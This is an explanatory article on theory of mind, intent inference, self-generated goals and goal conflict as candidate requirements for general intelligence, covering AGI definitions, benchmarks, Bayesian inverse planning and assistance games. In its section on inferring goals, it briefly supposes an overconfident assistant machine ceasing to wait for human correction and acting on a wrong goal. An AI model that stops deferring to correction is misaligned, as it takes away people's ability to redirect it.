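# Theory of mind, self-generated goals and the interpretation of vague intent as requirements for general intelligence in AI

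## What is general intelligence, and where do these four abilities come in?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence means competence across the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can do. An AI system with roughly human-level general intelligence would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg independently came up with it in 2001 for a book title. The term has since spread well beyond research, and people often use it to mean different things.

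OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid activity. Other definitions include physical tasks, such as going into an average American home and making coffee, or require a system to reach its results by human-like processes. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the disagreement over definitions to values. Calling something intelligent both describes and rates it, so choosing which abilities count is partly choosing what matters. This also applies to the four abilities discussed here.

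Most of the systems in question are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and reason. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal and observes the results as it goes. Many agents consist of a language model inside a harness, the software that gives the model memory, tools and a way to act. Researchers compare such systems with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many researchers hold that high benchmark scores do not amount to general intelligence, and they name abilities that the scores do not measure. Four of these abilities come up often.

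### The four abilities

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Suppose a woman leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and her husband then hangs them on a hook. Anyone who expects her to look in the drawer is using theory of mind, because the prediction is based on where she thinks the keys are, not where they are. Psychologists use situations like this in the false-belief test, which checks whether someone can predict what a person with a false belief will do.

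Intent inference means working out what a person wants from an instruction that leaves it partly unstated. For example, a manager might ask an assistant to clean up the sales spreadsheet before a meeting. The request is underspecified because it could mean fixing the formatting, deleting duplicate rows or correcting figures that look wrong. A good assistant works out what the manager wants from context, such as who will be at the meeting, or asks. Intent inference overlaps with theory of mind, since a wish is a mental state, but it also has to result in work that satisfies the person who made the request.

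A self-generated goal is one that a person or system both proposes and adopts, as when a retired teacher decides, without being asked, to map every bird's nest in the local park. Goal discovery, by contrast, means finding an objective that other people have already fixed, as when a child joins a playground game halfway through and works out how to win.

Finally, goals can conflict, so that fully achieving one means failing at another. For example, a father has promised to be at the school play at six and to send a client a report by the same hour. To handle this well, he must keep both promises in mind long enough to choose between them, postpone one or negotiate.

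### Why a high score may not show the ability

It would be convenient to test for each of these abilities and read off the result. Unfortunately, a high score has several possible explanations.

One problem with benchmark scores is leakage. Language models learn from huge quantities of text, which can include questions from public benchmarks, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) add in *A Definition of AGI* that companies sometimes train on material very close to the tests. They suggest rephrasing the questions, or asking similar but distinct ones, and checking whether performance holds up.

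Shortcuts are harder to rule out. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell was confident that chess involved planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Yet researchers learned very little about any of these when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains that people who have general abilities can use them to learn chess, but a program can play excellent chess without them. Developers can also increase a system's skill by giving it more data. Chollet points out that, given unlimited examples, a system could master any video game by doing little more than matching each new situation to the nearest stored one. The same reasoning applies to social tests. People predict where the woman will look for her keys by thinking about her belief, but a language model might exploit a regularity in how such stories are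 worded, and the score alone would not show the difference.

Some tests are narrower than the ability they are named after. One sample question for theory of mind in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework is whether Mary, who picks up a can of Pringles with moldy chips inside and walks to the cashier, is likely to know about the mold. A correct answer shows that a system can tell what a shopper cannot see, but not that it could follow what three people believe about one another through a long negotiation. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly treat success on a dataset as usually necessary for mastery of the task but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues note that quirks of a test's format can push scores up or down, so a low score is not conclusive either.

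Even a resemblance to human behaviour can mislead. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, text versions of 13 classic psychological tasks and compared their answers with published human data. In the Stroop task, a person might see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. Both people and models did worse when word and colour disagreed, but human accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, while the models' average fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. On the conflicting items, the models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, against 4.2% for people. Reporting only that the models show the Stroop effect would hide this difference. On false-belief questions, the models averaged 77.2% and people 98.3%. The warning about resemblance applies to models of any size, but these figures are weak evidence about the best current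 systems, because the largest model tested had 141 billion parameters and 51 of the 54 answered without reasoning first.

### Definitions that take the goal as given

If benchmarks are unreliable guides, a definition of intelligence might at least settle what to look for. The most ambitious attempt came from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions by psychologists and found the same elements in most of them: an individual deals with an environment, does not know everything about it in advance, and succeeds to some degree at some goal. They condensed this into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then wrote it as a formula:

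$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbol π stands for the agent, which can be any rule that picks the next action based on the history so far. The symbol μ stands for an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. The player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, watches them settle and keeps them if the guess was right. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and the money is the reward.

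$V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment over their whole interaction. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. E is the set of all such environments that have a computable description. Since there are infinitely many, they cannot all count equally, so each is weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. The weighted sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

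The formula gives sensible rankings in simple cases. Deep Blue gets a lot of reward in chess, which is a fairly complex environment, but almost none elsewhere, so its Υ is very low. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would rank above it.

No program can compute K exactly, so turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Another difficulty is that the weights rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

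The source of the agent's goal is important here. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal in, which would limit each agent to one goal, and telling the agent in words, which assumes a command of language that even a dog or a cat lacks. They settled on a reward signal, which the agent always tries to maximise. The environment determines what earns reward, and so implicitly defines the goal.

This choice affects the role of all four abilities. An agent that gave up reward to pursue its own project would score lower, so the definition gives no credit for self-generated goals in themselves. Goal conflict mostly disappears too, because the agent receives a single number that already reflects how much each outcome is worth. Theory of mind and intent inference can still help, because some environments contain other agents, including people who make vague requests and reward a good guess. But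 like a good memory, these abilities count only insofar as they increase the agent's reward. Legg and Hutter treat reasoning and planning the same way. They describe intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and their definition does not specify which ones an agent needs.

Chollet starts from the objection that skill is the wrong thing to measure, since developers can buy it with data or with built-in knowledge. On Chollet's definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With the notation slightly simplified, the formula is:

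$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

The average runs over the tasks T within some scope. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on doing so. C is a curriculum, a course of practice that brings the system up to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability that the system goes through it. In the denominator of the fraction, $P_T$ measures the priors, or how much of a solution the system contained at the start, and $E_{T,C}$ measures experience, or how much relevant new information it received during practice. In the numerator, $GD_{T,C}$ is generalization difficulty, the share of an adequate solution not already supplied by the system's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly during practice. If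 that program already performs adequately on the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

OpenAI Five, for example, beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play, but it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being able to play against it, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. Although its skill was high, its experience was enormous, so its contribution under the formula would be small.

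Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet ties the scope to tasks that matter to people, and argues that human intelligence is specialised. Chollet lists theory of mind among the knowledge that people may be born with, along with the expectation that some things in the world are agents with goals. A fair test should assume that everyone who takes it has this knowledge, so the test does not set out to measure theory of mind. Chollet also excludes language from the test, which rules out vague requests. Each task supplies the goal through a scoring function, and Chollet expressly does not model why a system should pursue a high score.

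*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though it accepts this as one sign of intelligence. The four abilities partly support that doubt. The series of tests that began with Chollet's paper has since moved towards testing such abilities. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the latest version as rewarding the ability to set one's own goals when the objective is unclear.

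### Definitions that list abilities

A different approach, taken by Burnell and colleagues (including Legg), is to list what people can do and check an AI system against the list. Their taxonomy has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions, which serve goal-directed behaviour. Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on the others. Burnell and colleagues consider only what a system accomplishes, not how. They hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. If they are right, at least some of the four abilities are required for general intelligence. They acknowledge that the connection between each faculty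 and real-world performance still needs empirical work.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its thinking. They based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which comes from human psychometrics, the science of mental testing. The theory groups mental abilities by how people's scores on many different tests rise and fall together. Each of the ten domains on the list counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% would mean AGI. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

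The two lists treat the four abilities quite differently.

| Ability | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Own entry, under social cognition | Own entry, under on-the-spot reasoning; 2 points of 100 |
| Intent inference | No entry of its own | No entry of its own |
| Self-generated goals | "Goal setting and maintenance", under executive functions | No entry; planning (1 point) starts from a given goal |
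| Goal conflict | "Conflict resolution", under executive functions | No entry |

The DeepMind entries are broader than their names suggest. "Goal setting and maintenance" covers goals that organise action, but does not distinguish goals an agent invents from steps toward goals it was assigned. An agent that is told to book a holiday and decides to find flights first has set a goal in this sense. "Conflict resolution" covers contradictory goals, but also conflicting information and competing responses. A natural test of it would be the Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A system could do well on that task without ever having faced contradictory goals, such as two promises it could not both keep.

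The taxonomy splits intent inference across several faculties. Theory of mind covers reasoning about desires and intentions. Social perception covers cues such as tone of voice, and language comprehension covers the meaning of the words. Abductive reasoning, which looks for the most likely explanation of a set of observations, covers inferring what someone wants from their words and the situation. Problem solving begins with "understanding and representing the problem". Tests that isolate one faculty at a time could miss a failure to combine them. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which proposes a rival taxonomy of 14 domains, comes closer to putting intent inference under a single heading. It has an entry for pragmatic competence, the use of language in context, and a separate one for theory of mind.

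The gap is wider in the psychometric list. GPT-4 scored 0 of the 2 points for theory of mind, and GPT-5 scored both. As a separate item, the ability is worth only those 2 points, although Hendrycks and colleagues note that other social skills enter through general knowledge and the reading of faces. A system with no theory of mind could still score up to 98% if the other items did not depend on it. The list probably omits goals because it comes from mental testing, where the examiner sets every task and the person taking the test has little occasion to invent a goal or choose between two. The closest item is adaptation, which resembles goal discovery in that it requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on one's guesses. GPT-5 scored 0 of 1 on it.

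GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. The largest deficit was in long-term memory storage, where both scored 0. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide such a failure and recommend publishing the full profile of scores. In August 2026 their website still gave scores for only these two models, so neither percentage describes a current system.

### Testing against a sample of adults

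Burnell and colleagues give no scores for real systems. They propose a protocol in three stages for producing them.

In the first stage, evaluators give a system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target specific abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that they cannot leak into training data. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and access to tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In the third stage, evaluators calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentages, one for each faculty, instead of a single total.

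The protocol addresses several of the objections to benchmarks. It makes leakage less likely, and its varied formats make lucky shortcuts less useful. But in its simplest version, the score for a faculty pools all the tasks within it, and social cognition includes negotiation, persuasion and other skills as well as theory of mind. A system could therefore beat the median adult on social cognition while failing false-belief tasks. For the four abilities, the results for individual tasks will be more informative than the profile.

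Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests, including in social cognition. To fill the gaps, DeepMind and the contest platform Kaggle offered $200,000 for new tests of five faculties, including executive functions and social cognition, as Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. Submissions closed on April 16, 2026, and the results were due on June 1. The contest produces tests, but human baselines and profiles will still be needed. *Gubernaut* (2026), which presents a controller for agents with simulated emotions, maps that controller's contribution onto the ten faculties but has no human baseline, so it skips the second stage.

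Two studies outside the DeepMind protocol compare models with people on similar abilities. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 14,381 items covering metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The best model surpassed the human average overall, but most models fell well short in metacognition and self-awareness. Li and colleagues conclude that awareness is a distinct capability and does not automatically improve as models get better at language or reasoning.

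CogBattery raises a more basic doubt about such categories. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into five groups by origin, including social reasoning and metacognition, and tested whether the groups helped predict models' scores. They left out one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task, starting from a general measure of performance on the other tasks. Adding scores from the same group did not reliably improve the predictions more than adding scores from random groups of equal size. A model's result on one social task may therefore reveal little about its result on another beyond what its general level already indicates. The study had only two or three tasks in a group and no frontier models, so it does not refute human-based taxonomies, but it is a good reason to test each ability directly rather than infer it from others in the same category.

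### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Scores of this kind measure capability, meaning what a system can do when a test calls for it. Burnell and colleagues distinguish this from propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, and leave propensities out of their taxonomy. Their examples include a system's willingness to take risks, its usual strategies for solving problems and the way it deals with people.

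Even in a laboratory task, a model can answer accurately without indicating which of its answers are more likely to be right. Hou and colleagues had models sort strings of letters according to a hidden grammar and then place a low or a high wager on each answer. It makes sense to bet more when surer, but 37 of the 54 models placed the same wager every time, including some that sorted the strings accurately. Similarly, in a test of general knowledge, the confidence that models stated separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well than people's confidence did, although the probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers did about as well as people. The models had usable information about their own reliability that their stated confidence did not reflect.

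For all four abilities, what a system can do may differ from what it tends to do. A model may correctly answer that the woman will look in the drawer, but give her directions that assume she knows about the hook when she asks for help finding her keys. An assistant may be able to list three readings of the spreadsheet request when asked, but otherwise pick one without comment and start deleting rows. When goals conflict, noticing the clash is a capability, while usually favouring one goal is a tendency. The distinction is especially hard to draw for self-generated goals. Almost any language model will propose a project on request, but the request is someone else's goal, and it is unclear whether the system would adopt a project without one.

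The harness also complicates matters, because a standing instruction to ask before deleting anything can change what an agent tends to do without changing the model. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its tools, since that is what people will use. They admit that this has an awkward consequence: the same model counts as more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

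## How can beliefs and aims be inferred from behaviour?

Beliefs and wishes can't be observed directly, so theory of mind and intent inference both depend on inferring them from what a person does or says. Cognitive scientists have expressed this reasoning in mathematical models, which define what it would mean for a system to predict people by reasoning about their beliefs rather than by using a shortcut.

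### Reasoning backwards from an action

According to *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), observers expect people to choose roughly the most efficient way of getting what they want, given what they believe. The paper introduces this account with the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Observers choose between such explanations by reversing the planning that leads from a goal to actions. This inverse planning works back from the actions to the goals that would have made them sensible.

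The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \, P(\text{goal})$$

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of each goal before the person acts. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal given the action.

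Suppose a man leaves his office at lunchtime, heading for either a café, with a prior of 0.6, or a food truck, with a prior of 0.4. At the corner he turns left, which he would do with probability 0.9 if he wanted the truck and 0.2 if he wanted the café. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the turn gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the truck and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the café. The posterior for the truck is therefore 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, which makes it the more likely goal.

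The likelihoods come from an assumption about how people choose. Baker and colleagues use the softmax rule, under which better actions are more probable but mistakes remain possible:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(a')}}$$

$Q_g(a)$ is the value of action a to someone with goal g, which for a walker might be the negative of the remaining walking time. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With β = 1 and time in minutes, the figures above fit a man for whom turning left shortens the walk to the truck by about 2.2 minutes and lengthens the walk to the café by about 1.4. If β were 0, he would turn at random, and the probability of the truck would stay at 0.4. If β were 2, the same turn would raise it to about 0.92, because the actions of someone who chooses more reliably are better evidence of their goal.

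In one experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. Their ratings closely followed the predictions of inverse planning. For instance, when the dot went round a wall with a gap in it, people gave less weight to the goal just beyond the gap, because the dot could have gone straight through. A simpler rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, matched people's judgements on direct paths but did much worse on complicated ones.

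### When the person is mistaken

The maze models assumed that the dot knew where everything was. People often do not, so an observer who is wrong about what someone knows can also be wrong about what they want. If the woman whose husband moved her keys opens the drawer, an observer who thinks she knows the keys are on the hook will conclude that she wants something else.

The same problem can arise with the walker. Suppose the food truck usually parks to the left of the corner but has moved to the right today, and the observer knows this. If the man wants the truck and has heard about the move, he will turn left with a probability of only 0.1. If he has not heard, the probability is still 0.9. The café is where it always was, so if he wants the café the figure is 0.2 either way. The observer thinks there is an even chance that he has heard, whatever he wants for lunch. That leaves four possibilities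 to compare after he turns left:

| Goal | Has he heard? | Prior | Probability of turning left | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Yes | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Café | No | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Truck | Yes | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Truck | No | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The most likely explanation is that he wants the truck and is about to be disappointed. The overall probability that he wants the truck is 0.625. An observer who assumed he had heard would put it at 0.25, and one who assumed he had not would put it at 0.75. The probability that he has not heard also depends on what he wants. It would rise to 0.9 if the observer learned that he wants the truck, and fall to 0.5 if the observer learned that he wants the café. The observer therefore has to infer belief and goal together.

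*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that infers beliefs and desires from whole sequences of actions. In its main example, a student walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this judged that he most wanted Mexican food, which appeared nowhere in the scene, and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building. The model reaches the same conclusion by combining the likelihoods of what he can see from where he stands, how seeing it changes his beliefs, and how he plans given those beliefs and his tastes.

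Across 73 such scenarios, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with people's average judgements about desires and 0.78 with their judgements about beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew the truth reached 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A handful of cues about the direction of movement, with weights fitted to people's answers, predicted the belief judgements about as well as the full model did (0.77), but did worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, people had to work out where three hidden food carts were from the way someone searched for them, and the cues reached 0.61 while the full model reached 0.91. A system that relied on such cues could look competent on one set of questions about beliefs and fail on another.

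### From actions to words

Choosing words is also an action, and listeners can infer a speaker's beliefs and aims from it. The philosopher Paul Grice noted that conversation is usually cooperative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* sets out his cooperative principle, which is to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. A more specific maxim, quantity, is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Because listeners expect cooperation, they can take "Can you pass the salt?" as a request even though it is phrased as a question.

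The rational speech acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this idea into inverse planning for words. In its basic form it has three layers, where u is an utterance and m is a possible state of the world:

$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto [u \text{ is true in } m] \, P(m)$$

$$S(u \mid m) \propto L_0(m \mid u)^{\alpha}$$

$$L_1(m \mid u) \propto S(u \mid m) \, P(m)$$

The literal listener, $L_0$, rules out the states in which the utterance is false. The square brackets equal 1 if the utterance is true in a state and 0 if it is false. The speaker, S, tends to choose words that would lead this listener to the truth, following the same softmax rule as before with α in place of β. The pragmatic listener, $L_1$, uses Bayes' rule to work out from the words what the speaker probably meant.

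Suppose a host asks a friend whether the guests have arrived, and the friend answers, "Some of them have." This is literally true even if all of them have. The friend could have said "none", "some" or "all", and before hearing the answer the host thinks it equally likely that none, some but not all, or all of the guests have arrived. Taken literally, "some" leaves two states with a probability of 1/2 each, while "all" leaves only one. With α = 1, a friend who knew that everyone had arrived would therefore say "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third of the time. A friend who knew that only part of the group had arrived would have to say "some", the only true option. The host, as the pragmatic listener, compares these probabilities of hearing "some", 1 and 1/3, and concludes that "not all" has a probability of 0.75. With α = 2, it would be about 0.83. As in the case of the gap in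 the wall, the host reasons that if everyone had arrived, the friend would probably have said so.

This works only if the friend knows the answer. If she has looked in only one of two rooms, "some" may be the most she can say, and the inference to "not all" is weaker. The host has to estimate what she knows as well as what she means, just as the observer at the corner had to estimate what the walker had heard.

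A vague request calls for similar reasoning about goals. A manager who asks for a spreadsheet to be fixed would probably have mentioned formatting if that were all they wanted changed. Because inferring mental states and interpreting implied meaning have so much in common, language models might use the same internal components for both. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *On Emergent Social World Models*, using behavioural tasks and experiments on the models' internal components, and report evidence for it.

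### Helping someone whose goal is uncertain

A helper also has to decide what to do while still unsure what the person wants. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell formalised this problem as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also known as an assistance game. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour what someone finds rewarding. An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, who are both scored by the person's reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine starts with a probability for each possible answer and updates these probabilities using the person's behaviour as evidence. Legg and Hutter's agent, by contrast, receives its reward as a number, so it doesn't have to infer what someone else wants.

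A machine that can order the walker's lunch ahead of time would save him 10 minutes by ordering at the right place and delay him by 20 by ordering at the wrong one. Before he reaches the corner, ordering at the café would delay him by 2 minutes on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2), and ordering at the truck would delay him by 8, so the machine should wait. Once he turns left in the original example, the probability that he wants the truck is 0.75, and ordering there would save him 2.5 minutes on average. But if the truck has moved and he may not have heard, that probability is 0.625, and the same order would delay him by 1.25 minutes on average. The machine would do better to tell him that the truck has moved, which helps him if he wants the truck and barely inconveniences him if he does not.

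A person who knows that the machine is watching can also help by choosing actions that make his goal clearer, such as crossing the street early to show where he is going, even if the route is slightly longer. Demonstrating a task the way one would do it alone is therefore not always the best way to teach it. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to animation, choosing characters' movements so that viewers will infer the intended goals, such as helping another character.

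Uncertainty about the walker's goal also gives the machine a reason to accept correction. If he cancels the order, that is evidence that the machine was wrong about what he wanted, but a machine already certain of his goal would learn nothing from it.

### Learning to predict people from examples

In all these models, researchers specify in advance that people have goals and beliefs and how these lead to action. A neural network might instead learn the connection from examples. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind explored this in 2018 with ToMnet, a system trained on the behaviour of simple artificial agents in small grid worlds. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, another summarised the current episode so far, and a third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. Some agents could see only a short distance. Without being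 programmed with the concept of a false belief, ToMnet learned that if an object moved while it was out of such an agent's sight, the agent would still tend to head for the old location. The worlds were tiny and the training examples plentiful, so it was an open question whether this kind of learning would extend to people.

Language models learn from text about people in a huge variety of situations, and they do not need a list of possible goals. But their assumptions are hard to inspect, whereas the designer of the walker model can investigate a bad prediction by checking the prior, the value of β and the assumption about what the walker has heard.

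Several proposals from 2026 try to combine the breadth of language models with explicit mental states. They build on world models, which predict how an environment will change in response to actions. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier research, distinguishes two kinds. Physical world models track properties such as position and material, while mental world models also track each agent's beliefs, intentions and emotions, along with what it remembers and notices about its own state.

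*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) describes a woman who looks away while someone moves her mug to a cabinet. A model that tracks only objects predicts that she will go to the cabinet. If she had watched the move, the objects would be in the same places, but she would act differently. No predictor given only the physical scene can be right in both cases.

Fei and Zhao's system, MENTIS, has a language model work through a scene in stages. The model first describes the physical situation and everyone's mental states, then works out what one person can see and know. For each of six possible actions, it simulates how the objects and the people's mental states would change. Finally, it scores the outcomes to predict which action that person will take. Fei and Zhao tested eight language models on 448 scenarios presented in text, images or video, and measured performance by F1, a score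 that combines precision and recall.

| Method | Average F1 of the eight models |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 63.3% |
| Reasoning step by step first | 74.6% |
| Majority vote over six reasoned answers | 77.9% |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8% |
| MENTIS without physical states | 71.4% |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9% |

People scored 98.5%. The procedure did little better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning when it left out mental states, which suggests that they account for much of its advantage. Physical states were at least as important, since beliefs about objects are of little use without information about the objects themselves. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained 26.4 points over answering directly on interpersonal scenes and 14.0 points on scenes about objects and resources.

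Fei and Zhao's results support the claim that explicit mental modelling helped these models predict human decisions on this benchmark, but not their conclusion that it is necessary. They designed both the system and the test, using the same categories of mental state. They included the majority vote to control for extra computation, but generating six answers may well take less computation than simulating six futures in several stages. The mental states also come from the language model itself, so MENTIS organises the model's learned guesses rather than replacing them with Bayesian calculation. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026), a related proposal from October, adds a simulation of how a person's mental state develops with experience.

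In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that researchers have built machine theory of mind systems without first defining what they are trying to build. Cuzzolin describes theory of mind as the problem of learning, over time, to understand how another agent thinks, and derives principles for a formal definition from psychology, neuroscience and AI. One principle is that a machine should keep updating its model of others as it gains experience. Another is that when it has no evidence about someone, it should simulate them using its own way of thinking. This is a reasonable starting point for people, who are broadly alike, but riskier for a machine whose thinking may differ from theirs in unknown ways.

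### Why the inference remains uncertain

Behaviour alone never settles what someone believes or wants. Baker and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that any action fits infinitely many goals. If a commuter takes a detour on her way home, an observer could explain every bend in the route by inventing another stop she wanted to make. Bayesian inference limits this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so only strong evidence can make them likely. If she passes the same shop whether she is coming from work or from the doctor, she probably means to go there. People seem to reason this way. When 23 participants predicted an agent's next route from its earlier ones, the predictions of a model that allowed for an intermediate stop had a correlation of 0.96 with their answers, while those of a model with only a final destination had a correlation of about zero.

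In the softmax rule, β and Q appear only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. A person who wants the truck and usually chooses well behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid it and usually chooses badly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that neither more observations nor a preference for simple explanations can settle such cases, so an observer has to assume something about how rational people are.

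That assumption can easily be wrong. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which applies inverse planning to situations described in language, uses the softmax rule but notes that it covers only unsystematic errors. Suppose the walker turns left every day out of habit, wherever he is going. His turns then provide no evidence about which lunch he prefers. An observer who kept using the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2 would still grow more confident that he prefers the truck, putting the probability at 0.75 after one day and 0.98 after three. In an assistance game, this confidence could lead the machine to stop waiting for correction and order the wrong lunch.

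One remedy is a more realistic model of how people plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) represents people as planners who look only a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. This method can infer goals even when someone backtracks or fails, which is often when help is most useful. It still depends on modelling people's limits correctly, and a habit is a different kind of limit from a short planning horizon.

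Better models of planning also tend to require more computation. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) estimates the computation needed for exact goal inference as roughly the number of possible goals, times the planning effort at each step, times the number of steps. With 1,000 goals, 100 units of planning effort and 20 steps, that is 2 million units. If each goal could go with any of 50 beliefs, it would be 100 million. To reduce the computation, the paper's method uses cues to propose a few likely goals and then tests them with inverse planning. In a game of spelling words by stacking lettered blocks, for example, seeing "i" on top of "n" suggests "pink". *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) goes beyond a fixed list of goals by representing a demonstrator's intent as a short computer program, which can specify subgoals and their order. Both approaches can handle far more goals than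 an exhaustive comparison could, but neither can identify the person's real goal if it is never among the candidates.

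## Do language models pass tests of theory of mind?

The theory of mind tests that researchers give language models come from work with chimpanzees and young children. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in their 1978 paper "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah films of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and let her choose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually picked the solution, but she could have done so by thinking about how to reach bananas rather than about what the man wanted. Several philosophers who commented on the paper proposed a stricter test, in which someone holds a false belief, so that knowing the facts is not enough to pass.

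Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test for children in 1983. In its story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The children had to point to where Maxi would look for it. None of those aged three to four reliably chose the first cupboard, the correct answer, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

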